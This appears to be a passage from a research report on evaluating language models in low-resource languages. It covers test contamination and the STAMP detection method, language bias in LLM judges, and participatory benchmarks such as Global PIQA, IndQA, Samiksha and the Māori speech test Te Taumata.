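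For low-resource languages, the more worrying leak is from a public English test to its translation into, say, Yoruba. Uppadhyay and colleagues cite Yao and colleagues as evidence for this, but that experiment tested leakage in the opposite direction. The available evidence is less direct. Abbas and colleagues cite Srivastava and colleagues (2025), who found that models recalled memorised English text when prompted in other languages, including lower-resource ones. *When Flores Bloomz Wrong* (2026) examined Bloomz, a model whose documented training data includes the FLORES translation test, and found that the leak can raise scores even for language pairs not in the training data. Since models transfer facts poorly between languages, a leaked English exam probably inflates a Yoruba score less than an English one, but nobody has measured by how much.

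Developers who translate English text to make training data can remove test questions first. For *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), a corpus in 36 languages, the developers searched the English sources for runs of 8 to 13 tokens that also appear in common benchmarks, and removed the matching documents before translation. Training with and without those documents showed no measurable difference. That is reassuring about this corpus, but the search cannot find paraphrased questions.

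### Looking for leaks with paraphrases

Outsiders usually cannot search a model's training data, but for some models they can see the probability assigned to each token. *STAMP Your Content* (Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi, 2025) presents STAMP, a method that uses these probabilities to look for leaks. It relies on models predicting a sentence better after training on that exact wording.

Before releasing a test, its makers have a language model write several paraphrases of every question. They publish one version and keep the rest private. Each version carries a watermark, a slight and invisible preference for certain words, set by a secret key. Later they measure a model's perplexity on every version. Perplexity is exp(average penalty per token), so it is lower when the model predicts the text better. For question i, they compute

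d_i = perplexity of the public version − average perplexity of the private versions

If the model never trained on the test, the differences should average about zero. If it did, they should be negative. A t-test checks whether the average is too far below zero to be chance:

t = d̄ / (s / √n)

Here d̄ is the average difference, s is the standard deviation of the differences, and n is the number of questions. With 600 questions, an average of −0.10 and a standard deviation of 1.2, t is about −2.0. An uncontaminated model would produce a value that low about 2% of the time.

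Rastogi and colleagues tested STAMP on a 1-billion-parameter model. They continued the model's training on 6.7 billion tokens, in which four benchmarks appeared once each. STAMP detected all four and produced no false positives on models that had not trained on those versions of the benchmarks.

Uppadhyay and colleagues applied the idea to nine existing datasets and seven open models released between July 2024 and February 2026. They used a large Qwen model to write nine paraphrases of each item, and flagged a model-language pair when the result had less than a 5% probability of arising by chance. Some of their results are below, including those for PAWS-X, which tests whether a model can tell if two sentences mean the same, and AfriMGSM, an African-language version of the mathematics test MGSM.

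| Dataset | Released | Pairs flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAWS-X | 2019 | 19 of 28 | 67.9% |
| MGSM | 2022 | 35 of 77 | 45.5% |
| AfriMGSM | 2024 | 26 of 124 | 21.0% |
| IndicParam | 2025 | 3 of 69 | 4.3% |
| Global-MMLU | 2024 | 5 of 292 | 1.7% |

A 5% threshold should flag about 5% of clean pairs by chance. For PAWS-X that would be one or two pairs, so the 19 flagged are strong evidence that something is wrong. For Global-MMLU it would be about 15, but the test flagged only five, all for Google's Gemma 3 12B.

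The low rate for Global-MMLU offers limited reassurance. Four of the seven models were released in or before December 2024, when the dataset came out, so they are very unlikely to have trained on it. The method also looks for memorised wording in each language, so it would not detect a model that had memorised the English MMLU, public since 2020, and could use those answers in Yoruba. All three IndicParam flags are for models older than the dataset. These flags are either false alarms or signs that the original exam papers were in the training data.

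Another problem is that STAMP, according to Rastogi and colleagues, cannot be applied to text already published, because the published version must come from the same process as the private ones. Models tend to find text written by language models more predictable than text written by people, so comparing a human-written question with machine-written paraphrases could hide a leak. The high rates for PAWS-X and MGSM are still hard to explain without a leak, and earlier studies using other methods flagged nine of ten models on PAWS-X. But the methods disagree about FLORES, where earlier work flagged all seven models tested and the paraphrase test flagged 1.2% of pairs.

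Leak detectors are probably weaker in low-resource languages. A language model that writes poor Yoruba produces uneven paraphrases, some clumsy and some with a changed meaning, which makes the differences vary more. If the standard deviation in the example above doubled to 2.4, t would shrink to about −1.0 and the test would miss the same leak. The watermark also works token by token, so it is less dependable in languages whose words the tokeniser splits into many small pieces.

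Uppadhyay and colleagues ran into the same difficulty with a second method, in which a model has to pick out an original test item from among four near-copies that GPT-4.1 made by replacing words with synonyms. On AfriMGSM, models picked the original in 45.7% of cases in English and 15.3% in the other languages, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. But the near-copies differed from the originals by as little as 5.8% in Amharic, against 48.1% for English Global-MMLU, so the task was almost impossible in some languages. The results also depended on the test's name. When the researchers changed only the label on 100 English questions from AfriMGSM to MGSM, one model's recognition rate changed by 23 points. A low contamination rate in a low-resource language may therefore mean only that the detector does not work in that language.

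### What developers disclose

Developers could settle many of these questions by reporting what they trained on and what they tested. Uppadhyay and colleagues checked the reports, model cards and blog posts for 23 model releases from 2024 to 2026 (15 open and 8 closed). They gave each release one point for each of five disclosures: the languages in the training data, any multilingual test, the languages tested, a method for detecting contamination, and the results of that method.

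The releases averaged 1.87 points out of 5, with 2.47 for open models and 0.75 for closed ones. Eight of the 23 releases (35%) reported no multilingual dataset, and 20 (87%) included no contamination analysis. The three that included one were all open models, and their developers used methods designed for English tests. No closed release disclosed the mix of languages in its training data.

Only four releases reported safety tests in several languages: Cohere's Tiny Aya and Command A, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The rest either tested safety only in English or reported no safety tests.

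The releases that do report multilingual scores are also hard to compare. The most popular multilingual tests, INCLUDE, FLORES-200 and MGSM, each appear in only four of the 23 reports, and tests written in the languages themselves hardly appear. The developers of Sarvam, a model trained on 22 Indian languages, relied mainly on their own new test, scored by an LLM judge.

Companies may have run tests that they did not report. The audit may also undercount what companies have published. It lists "GPT", without naming a version, among the releases with little multilingual evidence, although OpenAI has published per-language scores for GPT-4o and GPT-5.

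### Counting matching words

Older automatic measures score translations, summaries and other free-form answers by their overlap with a human-written reference. BLEU, used for translation, counts the words and short runs of words that the output shares with the reference, and ROUGE does much the same for summaries. Under exact match, an answer is correct only if it is identical to the reference. In speech recognition, the word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in the reference.

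Uppadhyay and colleagues point out that researchers developed these measures largely on English, where words change little. In Swahili, a verb carries its subject and tense in one word. Suppose the reference is "I have bought a book" and the model writes "I bought a book":

| Language | Reference | Model's answer | Reference words matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | I have bought a book | I bought a book | 4 of 5 |
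| Swahili | Nimenunua kitabu | Nilinunua kitabu | 1 of 2 |

Both answers differ from the reference in meaning to the same degree, but the English answer matches 80% of the reference and the Swahili answer 50%. This gap is not evidence of how well the model handles either language.

Unsettled spelling causes a similar problem. People who type Bhojpuri in Latin letters may write "the milk is hot" as *doodh garam ba* or *dudh garam baa*. A Bhojpuri speaker would read both without trouble, but only *garam* matches. If the reference used the first spelling and a speech recogniser produced the second, its word error rate would be 67% even though it had recognised every word correctly.

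Measures that compare letters instead of words, such as chrF, reduce both problems, because *nimenunua* and *nilinunua* share most of their letters. But no overlap measure accounts for meaning. "Do not boil the milk tonight" contains every word of "Boil the milk tonight" but gives the opposite instruction.

### Language models as judges

An LLM judge can identify differently worded answers that mean the same, at least in a language it handles well. It is also fast and cheap, so it is tempting to use where qualified speakers are hard to find. But its scores can depend on an answer's language as well as its quality.

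Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, measured this using requests and answers that professionals had translated from English into 22 other languages. Since the content was the same in all 23 languages, an unbiased judge should have given each language about the same average score. The team tested four models prompted to score answers from 1 to 5 and four reward models, which are trained to output a number for how good an answer is and are used by developers in post-training.

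The prompted judges gave average scores of 3.71 in Hindi, 3.51 in Greek, 3.25 in English and 3.20 in Italian. The reward models tended to give higher scores to languages with less web text (rank correlation −0.81). The prompted judges' rubrics were in the language of each answer, so differences between rubrics might explain some of the judges' bias. However, the reward models had no rubric and showed the same pattern.

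A difference of about half a point in how judges score two languages can reverse a conclusion about which one a model handles better. The judges in the study gave identical content 0.46 points more in Hindi than in English. Suppose a judge rates a model 3.4 in English and 3.6 in Hindi. The model seems better in Hindi, but subtracting the 0.46 points lowers its Hindi score to 3.14, which is below its English score.

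The effect is more serious when a developer uses a fixed cut-off, for example to filter out unsafe answers. Zhou and colleagues set cut-offs that about half of all answers would pass and applied them to every language. In the worst cases, the share that passed differed by more than 40 percentage points between languages. On safety questions, 23% of English answers and 67% of Ukrainian answers passed one reward model's cut-off.

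The usual way to validate a judge would not detect this bias. Researchers show the judge a better and a worse answer in the same language and count how often it picks the better one. If a judge adds half a point to everything in Hindi, both answers gain equally and the choice stays the same. Zhou and colleagues describe accuracy on this check as above 90%, but their averages range from 80% to 91% depending on the judge, so the judges were somewhat less reliable at ranking answers than the paper suggests.

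Nobody has fully explained why the scores go up. Across languages, judges gave higher scores where the text was harder for the underlying model to predict. But within a single language, harder text did not consistently get higher scores, and language was still associated with scores after the researchers controlled for predictability. Subtracting a fixed amount for each language reduced the gap in pass rates by 61% on average. That correction relies on software to identify the language, which can mislabel mixed text. When the researchers wrapped Hindi safety prompts in English, the software labelled 44% of them as English, and the share passing under the English cut-off rose from 50% to 75%.

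The pattern also held for newer judges. GPT-4.1 mini's pass rates on safety questions differed by up to 20 points between languages, and Qwen3-32B's by up to 33. But all 23 languages have at least a moderate amount of text online. The "lower-resource" ones are languages such as Greek, Hebrew and Hindi, so the study cannot show what happens in Yoruba or Bhojpuri.

Results from African languages suggest that automatic judges are not always too generous. For *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026), a language-tutoring project, native speakers and GPT-5.2 graded 100 samples of tutoring answers across ten African languages, and the speakers mostly gave higher scores. This does not contradict Zhou and colleagues, who compared languages with each other rather than judges with people. The speakers may have been lenient, but lowering GPT-5.2's scores to correct for assumed generosity would mostly have moved them further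 from the speakers' scores.

Language bias also varies from judge to judge. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) had judges choose between an English answer and one in another language. Some, such as Aya Expanse 32B, almost always picked the English answer, while others almost always picked the non-English one. In *Does the Judge Prefer English?*, Yin (2026) gave four judges 419 pairs of answers in English, in Chinese and in a mixture. Changing the language reversed 10.7–14.4% of their decisions, and all four were most accurate in English. But when two answers differed only in language, the judges usually called a tie, and otherwise chose Chinese more often than English.

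### When judges work

Automatic judges can do well when they have been trained on similar tasks. Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri (2026), in *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge*, compared judges in English, Spanish and Basque. They trained small open models on examples of scored answers and tested them on a benchmark built in the same way. In Basque, a trained judge with 8 billion parameters, based on a model adapted to that language, reached a correlation of at least 0.74 with the correct scores, compared with 0.70 for GPT-5.2. The judges also did better when the scoring instructions were in English and only the request and the answer were in Basque or Spanish.

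In that benchmark, GPT-4o wrote answers to fit each score from 1 to 5, and those scores counted as correct. Zubiaga and colleagues also used a second benchmark of 2,000 items scored by people. GPT-5.2's scores correlated best with people's, at 0.68 in English, 0.58 in Spanish and 0.61 in Basque, while the small trained judge reached only about 0.3 in Basque. A correlation of 0.61 means that GPT-5.2's scores account for 37% of the variation in people's scores, which is enough to help compare models over many answers but not to trust the grade of any one answer. The Basque figure may still be optimistic, because people scored the English answers and software then translated them, so the test could not show whether a judge can detect bad Basque.

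A large general model therefore seems the safer choice for an unfamiliar task, though a small trained judge can match or beat it on a familiar one. Researchers have built a capable model for Basque, which is unusual for a low-resource language, and the same approach would be much harder in a language without one.

### Checking a judge before using it

Many researchers use language models as judges without checking them in the languages concerned. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviews 33 papers from a large archive of language-processing research. GPT models served as judges in 26 papers, and 15 papers relied on a single family of models. Twenty-three compared the judge with human scores or an answer key in at least one language, sometimes only English. One paper built a dialogue judge for five languages but compared it with human judgments only in English. Eight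 papers made no such comparison, and three of those judged text in low-resource languages, including Nepali and Yoruba.

The review also collects earlier evidence that judges are less reliable in such languages. Fu and Liu (2025) found that judges' verdicts on 25 languages agreed poorly, with an average kappa of about 0.3 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). Neither larger models nor multilingual training directly improved this. Watts and colleagues (2024) found that judges' direct scores agreed less with people's in Bengali and Odia, and also on questions with local cultural detail. Uppadhyay and colleagues cite similar findings from Samiksha, a community-built test of health chatbots.

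The review recommends validating a judge in every language where it will be used, and having people grade at least a sample of the answers. Where reference answers exist, it advises keeping conventional measures such as chrF alongside the judge, partly because these measures can reveal text in the wrong variety of a language. It also recommends looking beyond language to cultural competence and specialised fields such as medicine and law. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) adds that researchers need to validate the way they prompt the judge in each language too.

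A sample can be fairly small and still change the result. Suppose a judge accepts 80% of a model's answers in Yoruba, and Yoruba speakers grade 200 of them, chosen at random:

| | Speakers accept | Speakers reject |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 112 | 48 |
| Judge rejects | 8 | 32 |

The judge and the speakers agree on 144 answers, or 72%. Given how often each side accepts answers, chance alone would produce 56% agreement, so kappa is (0.72 − 0.56)/(1 − 0.56), or 0.36. The speakers accept 120 answers, so the better estimate of the model's success rate is 60%, with a margin of error of about 7 points, rather than the judge's 80%.

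The speakers' grades can also be wrong. People disagree about what a good answer is, and someone who does not know a text's dialect may mark it down unfairly. The review therefore recommends that researchers report who the graders were, how well they knew the language and the subject, and which groups of speakers they represent.

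## Tests designed with speakers: methods and a worked case

In participatory evaluation, speakers of a language help decide what a test covers, how it works or what counts as a good answer, rather than only grading a sample of answers. Some projects only ask them to correct translations, while others have them write the questions or choose the topics and scoring criteria. In principle, a community could control the whole test.

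### Correcting translated questions

*Global PIQA* (2025), a test of everyday common sense, includes a set of translated questions that speakers corrected. Two native English speakers wrote 109 questions, each with four possible answers, about such things as what objects are made of, how they fit together and what happens first, and avoided anything tied to a particular culture. Google's Gemini translated the questions into 131 language varieties, and at least one native speaker of each variety checked the translations.

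The speakers changed an average of 25 characters per question. In Ekpeye, a language of southern Nigeria, the average was 274, so the software's version must have been close to useless.

Some questions could not be translated into every variety. One depended on the difference between melting and dissolving sugar, but at least 25 of the varieties use the same verb for both. The organisers dropped that question and five others from every version, which left 103. They dropped two more from the Ekpeye version only, because Ekpeye has no words for north, south, east and west. Urhobo, another Nigerian language, has only three colour words (red, white and black), so its translator adapted loanwords for blue and yellow. Speakers could show that a question made no sense in their language, but they could not replace it with a better one.

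Many projects skip even this check. *Global PIQA* notes that researchers training Cohere's Aya model machine-translated PIQA, an older English test, into 93 languages without having people verify the text. The wider Aya project did involve speakers directly in collecting example instructions in many languages, but that collection is for training models, not testing them.

### Writing the questions

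For the other part of *Global PIQA*, speakers wrote the questions themselves. The organisers recruited them through online communities and networks such as Masakhane, a network of researchers on African languages. More than 350 people, most of them language-technology researchers, took part from over 65 countries in return for co-authorship. The final set has 100 questions in each of 136 language varieties, each with one right and one wrong answer.

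The organisers asked for things that an average native speaker would know, and suggested local foods, objects, customs and folklore as subjects. One group spent a month adapting sentences it had heard from family and friends. Another read its questions aloud to parents and grandparents to check that they sounded natural. Of the 146 groups, 128 drafted everything by hand. Language models were not much help to the others. Two of the groups that had a model write first drafts reported keeping 15% and 22% of them.

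The organisers still made the final selection, removing about 2,000 of the 31,000 questions submitted, mostly by reading English translations. Where the writers had not already marked a question as culturally specific, one organiser, a native English speaker, used the translation to judge whether it was. By this count, 60% of the final questions are culturally specific, but the share is 100% in Yoruba and 3% in Canadian French. The organisers acknowledge that a model can often work out the answer to such a question without knowing the dish or festival it mentions.

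A 2026 revision tested models including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1, and some averaged over 90% on both parts. LLM Stats' *Global PIQA*, a page that tracks published scores, lists Gemini 3 Pro first with 93.4%. Gemma 4 31B, the best open model in the revision, averaged 82.4% on the translated questions. Its average was 88.1% in European languages and 60.5% in the languages of sub-Saharan Africa.

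The table shows the best score by any model in six African languages. Guessing would score 25% on the translated questions and 50% on the others, so the last two columns estimate the share of questions the model answered correctly without guessing.

| Language | Translated questions | Speakers' own questions | Known, translated | Known, speakers' own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hausa | 99% | 98% | 99% | 96% |
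| Yoruba | 93% | 90% | 91% | 80% |
| Plateau Malagasy | 95% | 76% | 93% | 52% |
| Lingala | 92% | 72% | 89% | 44% |
| Isoko | 60% | 96% | 47% | 92% |
| Idoma | 37% | 75% | 16% | 50% |

The Hausa and Yoruba scores are far better than those of 2024 models on other tests. In Lingala, the score is 20 points lower on the speakers' own questions than on the translated ones, and the estimated share of known answers is half as large. The organisers infer that models know the language better than the culture. That may be right, but the two sets of questions may also differ in difficulty. In Isoko the pattern is reversed, probably because the speakers' questions were easy to answer from a few familiar words. In Sundanese, spoken in Indonesia, the best model got only 70% of the speakers' questions right, although just 6% of them are culturally specific. Something other than culture must have made them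 hard.

The sets are also small. With 100 questions, a score of 72% has a margin of error of about 9 points.

### Writing the scoring criteria

Common-sense questions can be graded with one right and one wrong option, but answers to requests for advice or an explanation need some other standard. OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) describes a test in which experts set a separate standard for each question. The test has 2,278 questions about Indian culture and everyday life in 12 languages, including Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. The 261 experts, all from India, included journalists, a Kannada dictionary editor and a chess grandmaster.

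For each question, the experts wrote an ideal answer and a list of things that a good answer should include or avoid, each worth a number of points. A language model checks an answer against the list. If the items were worth 5, 3 and 2 points and an answer satisfied the first and last, it would score 7 out of 10, or 70%.

OpenAI, not the experts, decided which questions stayed in the test, and it kept only those that most of its own strongest models had failed to answer acceptably. This leaves room for models to improve but guarantees low scores and, as the company acknowledges, may put its models at a disadvantage against those of other developers. GPT-5 still came first at launch in November 2025, with 34.9%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 34.3% and GPT-4o 20.3%, according to Adda247, an Indian exam-preparation site. All three models are now out of date.

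GPT-5's score of 34.9% comes from questions that earlier models had answered poorly, so it does not mean that the model would fail on two-thirds of what Indians might ask about their culture. OpenAI also warns against comparing scores between languages, since each language has different questions.

### Controlling the whole test

A community in full control of a test would decide whether to have one, what it covers, who may run it and what happens to the results. Neither IndQA nor *Global PIQA* gives communities this much control, though *Global PIQA* says that researchers should ask them whether and how they want their languages included.

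*Samiksha*, by Bhat, Hamna and colleagues, describes two projects that gave people more say over the standards. For STELA, researchers held discussion groups with under-represented communities in the United States, who worked out rules for how a chatbot should behave. Qadri and colleagues held workshops in which South Asian communities defined their own measures of whether AI represented their cultures well. But in both projects, researchers started the work and chose its subject. Control over the finished test also depends on who owns the data.

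### Samiksha's healthcare pilot

Speakers and local organisations have a say in the topics, questions and scoring criteria of Samiksha, a test of advice for people in India. Karya, which pays people across India for data work, runs it with Microsoft Research India and the Collective Intelligence Project, which involves the public in decisions about AI. An earlier study with Karya's workers, *Pariksha* (2024), collected 90,000 human ratings of 30 models in ten Indian languages. Samiksha added interviews with organisations that already help people with the problems the test covers.

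The team first tried the method on healthcare in the summer of 2025. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2025), presented at the human-computer interaction conference CHI 2026, describes this pilot. Five health organisations suggested topics, and 15 speakers of Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam wrote 810 questions. Twenty-three speakers then rated three models' answers.

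The raters, who had no medical training, found it hard to judge whether an answer was accurate, even when the team asked only for their general impression. In the main study, the team instead asked whether raters would trust the answer. The raters had also given most answers top marks for relevance and completeness, and the few lower marks were hard to interpret, so in the main study the team asked them to tick specific faults. The team also asked for a spoken explanation of only one rating per answer, because explaining all four had taken too long.

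The pilot also tried to use real questions. Speakers adapted 260 English questions from the logs of a working health chatbot into each of the three languages. Many made little sense outside the original conversation. One was "how to take the shadow pill", and others named medicines or government schemes that were not relevant in another region. The team left all of these out of the ratings, and the main study used only newly written questions. This solved the missing context, but Hamna and colleagues observe that people who invent questions tend to write calm requests for information, while real users more often have something urgent to ask.

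The examples shown to writers influenced even the questions they invented. After seeing an example about snakebite, several writers asked about rat bites. An example about pregnant women avoiding mango and jackfruit may have prompted a question about papaya leaves. In the main study, checkers rejected questions based directly on the examples.

### From interviews to 23,785 questions

For the main study, the researchers interviewed 14 civil society organisations that work on health, law, finance or education, seven of which already ran chatbots. The interviewees described what people ask, how they phrase it, and what makes an answer useful or harmful. The researchers sorted their notes into eight themes for each field, such as senior care, loans, and property and inheritance. They wrote example questions for each theme and drew up scoring criteria from the interviews.

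Karya then trained native speakers to write questions on these themes. The training covered what a chatbot is, how it differs from a search engine and what mistakes it makes. The writers were to ask only what they would really ask an expert or a chatbot, and to avoid anything that sounded like an exam question. One Kannada question comes from a person with diabetes who is tired of taking tablets and wants to keep the disease away without them. In a Marathi question, the writer's family wants the writer to become a doctor, but the writer prefers computers. Neither question has a single correct answer, so the team did not write an answer key.

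Language experts checked every question and rejected any that were unclear, generic or off topic, or that revealed personal information. They also checked that each writer's questions were varied. This left 23,785 questions in 11 languages: Assamese, Bengali, Gujarati, Hindi, Kannada, Malayalam, Marathi, Punjabi, Tamil, Telugu and Indian English. Each language has about 540 questions per field. The team presented the first results in December 2025, according to Karya's *End of The Year 2025* (2025).

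Seventeen models answered the questions in up to 400 words. The prompt included the field and the language but not where the person lived. Speakers rated the answers of 14 models. The other three gave inconsistent or unusable answers, so the researchers left them out. One kept repeating the prompt, and another wrote in Latin letters.

### Scoring an answer about an electricity bill

A speaker who rates a single answer judges it on four criteria, each worth 1 to 3 points:

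| Criterion | 3 points | 2 points | 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content (four possible faults, such as irrelevant or missing information) | No faults | One fault | Two or more |
| Language (four possible faults, such as bad grammar or poor choice of words) | No faults | One fault | Two or more |
| Trust | Would trust it completely | Would trust it after checking | Would want an expert to check it |
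| Local knowledge | Complete understanding of the local context | Partial understanding | No understanding |

The overall score is the average of the four:

S = (s_content + s_language + s_trust + s_local)/4

One of the Bengali questions was why paying the electricity bill online saves a little money and whether it is safe. A model's answer mentioned bKash, Nagad and Rocket, which are payment services in Bangladesh. The question came from India, where people would use UPI or PhonePe.

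Suppose a rater in Kolkata decides that this answer does not fully address the question, which is one content fault. She finds nothing wrong with the Bengali, would trust the answer only after checking it, and sees no understanding of her local context. (These ratings are invented.) The score is then

S = (2 + 3 + 2 + 1)/4 = 2.0

If she had objected only to the local context, the answer would have scored 2.5, because the other three criteria would each have earned 3 points. An answer written for the wrong country can therefore score fairly well. Averages also don't reflect how serious a fault is, because a misspelling and a passage of bad grammar each count as one language fault.

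Raters can also say they cannot judge the local context because nobody there would ask the question. Bhat and colleagues record this as −1. They presumably leave that value out of the average, since including it would give an otherwise perfect answer a score of 2.0, lower than one that showed no local understanding.

The model's mistake is understandable. Bengali is the national language of Bangladesh and the main language of the Indian state of West Bengal, so the language of the prompt was a poor guide to which country the person was in, and nothing else in the prompt indicated it. Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that models cannot be expected to account for a location that nobody has given them, and suggest that asking for it would be a better reply. However, their test does not encourage this, because each model gets only one reply and a rater could reasonably mark "Where do you live?"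 as not fully answering the question.

The same confusion affected two other Bengali answers. One, about returning a dress bought online, mixed Indian and Bangladeshi authorities. The other, about whether an employer had to give paid leave for training, cited Bangladeshi labour law. Citing the wrong country's law is probably more dangerous than the mistake about payments, because a person in Kolkata will soon notice that she does not have bKash but may not know that a law does not apply to her.

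### What speakers noticed

Bhat and colleagues read through 4,749 rated answers to find out why some had scored badly, and found other problems besides wrong countries. When a Kannada speaker asked what services the village health centre offered and whether it performed surgery, the model presented general information about such centres as a description of "our village" centre. Another Kannada answer described the benefits of crop insurance to farmers but did not name any government scheme or explain how to claim.

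Some answers also sounded translated. A Gujarati reply about choosing a job translated English expressions such as "stepping stone" word for word. Raters objected to a Tamil answer on marriage law because it mixed two scripts and moved between casual speech and legal language. A Malayalam answer about food and medicine for breastfeeding mothers used so many drug names that an ordinary reader would struggle to follow it.

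The models differed most on local knowledge, one of the four criteria. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored highest on it, 0.30 points ahead of Aya Expanse 32B, which scored lowest. Differences between languages were larger, with a gap between the best and worst overall scores of 0.73 in Assamese and 0.17 in Kannada. Much of the Assamese gap may be due to Aya Expanse, which came last there and officially supports only Hindi and English among the languages tested.

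Health had the lowest average of the four fields, 2.58, while education and finance had the highest, 2.65. The differences are small, but health also did worst when raters compared two answers.

### Three verdicts on GPT-5

The study used two ways of asking people for their opinion. In one, they scored a single answer on the four criteria. In the other, they saw two answers to the same question and chose the better one, or said that both were good or both were bad. LLM judges did similar tasks more than a million times. The results for GPT-5, a 2025 model that OpenAI has since replaced, depended heavily on who was judging and how:

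| Judged by | Method | First place | GPT-5's place |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | One answer at a time | Qwen3-235B-Instruct | Last of 14 |
| People | Two answers compared | Gemma 3 27B | Second of 14 |
| LLM judges | One answer at a time | GPT-5 | First of 17 |
| LLM judges | Two answers compared | GPT-5 | First of 14 |

Bhat and colleagues call the contrast between the first and third rows the "GPT-5 paradox". They suggest that LLM judges favour certain patterns in GPT-5's writing, while people notice subtler things. This may explain part of the contrast, but it cannot explain all of it, because people also ranked GPT-5 near the top when they compared answers, and first in Kannada and Telugu. The contrast therefore depends partly on how people were asked. A study that used only comparisons would have found much closer agreement between people and LLM judges on GPT-5.

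The form of the questions may explain the difference. GPT-5's answers tended to be long and full of jargon and abbreviations, and its language was weaker outside English. A rater with a list of faults would mark an answer down for each of these, but might still prefer it to a shorter one that left out something important. This is a guess. To test it, the same people would have to judge the same answers in both ways and explain their choices.

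The two methods also give different impressions of how good the models are overall. On single answers, the 14 models averaged 2.57 out of 3. When people compared two answers, they judged both bad in 23.8% of cases (39.3% in Tamil) and both good in only 0.6%. The high average on single answers is therefore weak evidence that people were satisfied.

GPT-5 came last, but the gap between it and the best model was small. On a scale from 1 to 3, GPT-5 averaged 2.43 and the best model averaged 2.68. Over the four criteria, this difference of 0.25 adds up to one point per answer, the equivalent of one extra fault. The range would probably have been wider if people had also rated the three models that the researchers left out.

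The ranking of the middle models is uncertain. People rated about 1,000 single answers for most models and about 4,000 for five. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 (an assumption), an average over 1,000 answers has a margin of error of about 0.03. The standard deviation between the models' averages was 0.06, so many neighbouring models would be too close to rank reliably. When two people rated the same answers, their ratings produced the same top three but agreed less about the models below.

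### How far people and LLM judges agreed

The overall rank correlation between people and LLM judges was 0.27. The measure, Kendall's tau, looks at every pair of models and asks whether both rankings put them in the same order:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order)/all pairs

A τ of 0.27 across 14 models means that people and LLM judges agreed on the order of about 58 of the 91 pairs and disagreed on about 33. Two unrelated rankings of 14 models would produce a τ at least this far from zero nearly one time in five. Bhat and colleagues call the agreement weak to moderate, but with so few models the result is also compatible with no agreement beyond chance.

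In the pilot, people's scores for individual answers had a correlation of about 0.13 with those of the LLM judges. The two judges agreed with each other much more (0.40). People gave lower scores for missing information and small factual errors that the judges often overlooked. The main study's higher correlation of 0.27 does not show that the judges improved, because it compared rankings of models rather than scores for individual answers.

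Judges agreed more closely with people when they were shown examples of human ratings. The researchers gave one judge, based on the Indian model Sarvam-M, examples in the same language and field on which two people had fully agreed. Its rank correlation with people rose by 80%, and GPT-5 fell from first to sixth in its ranking. Another judge, based on Qwen3, already agreed with people fairly well and improved only a little. The examples came from the same study as the ratings used to check the judges, so the gain could be smaller with new questions or new raters.

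### Who and what Samiksha leaves out

Samiksha covers some of India's most widely spoken languages, several of which still count as low-resource. *Global PIQA* lists Gujarati, Kannada, Malayalam and Telugu at level 1 of the 2020 scale, the same level as Bhojpuri. But each of the first four is the official language of at least one Indian state, with schools and newspapers, so the results may not carry over to languages without such support. Samiksha does not include Bhojpuri, but it is one of six languages in Sanmati, another Karya project, in which 20,000 low-income women helped to identify gender bias in language data. The project's next phase is to build a test from their work.

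The participants may also differ from those who most need good advice. The pilot's 15 question writers were aged 19 to 36, all but one had studied beyond secondary school, and all used chatbots regularly. If the writers in the main study were similar, the questions about elderly parents came mostly from their children.

Having raters judge trust instead of accuracy made their task easier, but it left the facts unchecked. A person can trust a confident answer about papaya leaves and dengue that is medically wrong, or distrust a correct one because it contradicts what her grandmother told her. The ratings are useful for judging whether an answer would persuade people like the raters, but a health service would also need to know whether the answer was safe to follow.

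The team held workshops in which 11 experts from six organisations discussed a small selection of answers on health, education and finance. The team held none on law, where answers that did well on language and content were least trusted. The health experts warned that if a chatbot tells someone with worrying symptoms to see a doctor but also suggests yoga or a home remedy, that person may, out of fear, try the remedy first and delay treatment. An ordinary rater could easily miss this danger. The finance experts said that many answers assumed access to a bank, while the people they work with often borrow informally. An expert from Nagaland, in India's north-east, objected to career advice that favoured digital courses, because many young people there hope to move to a big city and train in beauty and spa work.

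The workshops took place mainly in English and dealt mostly with English questions and answers. Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that this limited what the experts could say about language, and plan to use more languages in future. The focus on English also left nearly all of the answers in the other ten languages without confirmation from a doctor, lawyer or financial adviser that the advice was correct.

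## Consent, ownership, pay and the limits of participation

Speakers had a large say in Samiksha's questions and scoring, but three organisations designed and ran the project. Te Hiku Media, a Māori radio station in the far north of New Zealand, has gone further and built a test that it owns. The station represents five tribes, according to Indigenous Business Review's *Teaching the machines to speak*. It has recorded elders for decades to help revive the Māori language.

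### A Māori test of speech recognition

Te Hiku wanted software to transcribe its archive and needed to measure how well the software worked. One public option was FLEURS, a speech test made up of recordings of people reading sentences from the FLORES translation test. In *Fit for our purpose, not yours*, a paper from the 2024 NeurIPS machine learning conference, Duncan, Leoni and colleagues explain why the station considered FLEURS unfit.

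Duncan and colleagues marked the Māori data as they would mark a student's work. The sentences come from Wikipedia, and only four mention Māori people, all about their arrival in New Zealand some 800 years ago. The translator described heavy traffic as *taumaha*, a word for physical or emotional weight. Many sentences follow English grammar or have macrons, the marks for long vowels, in the wrong place. Apparently only four people read the sentences aloud, two of them with poor pronunciation. Readers sometimes departed from the text, so a model that transcribed those recordings correctly would lose marks. Duncan and colleagues give examples but no overall error rate, so it is unclear how much of the data is bad.

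Their own test, Te Taumata, has about ten hours of speech, mostly from interviews. One person transcribed each recording and a senior language expert reviewed the transcript.

| | Te Taumata | FLEURS (Māori) |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers | 37 | 4 |
| Sentences | 4,835 | 1,211 |
| Different sentences | 4,588 | 421 |
| Words | 89,277 | 30,794 |
| Different words | 6,402 | 2,033 |

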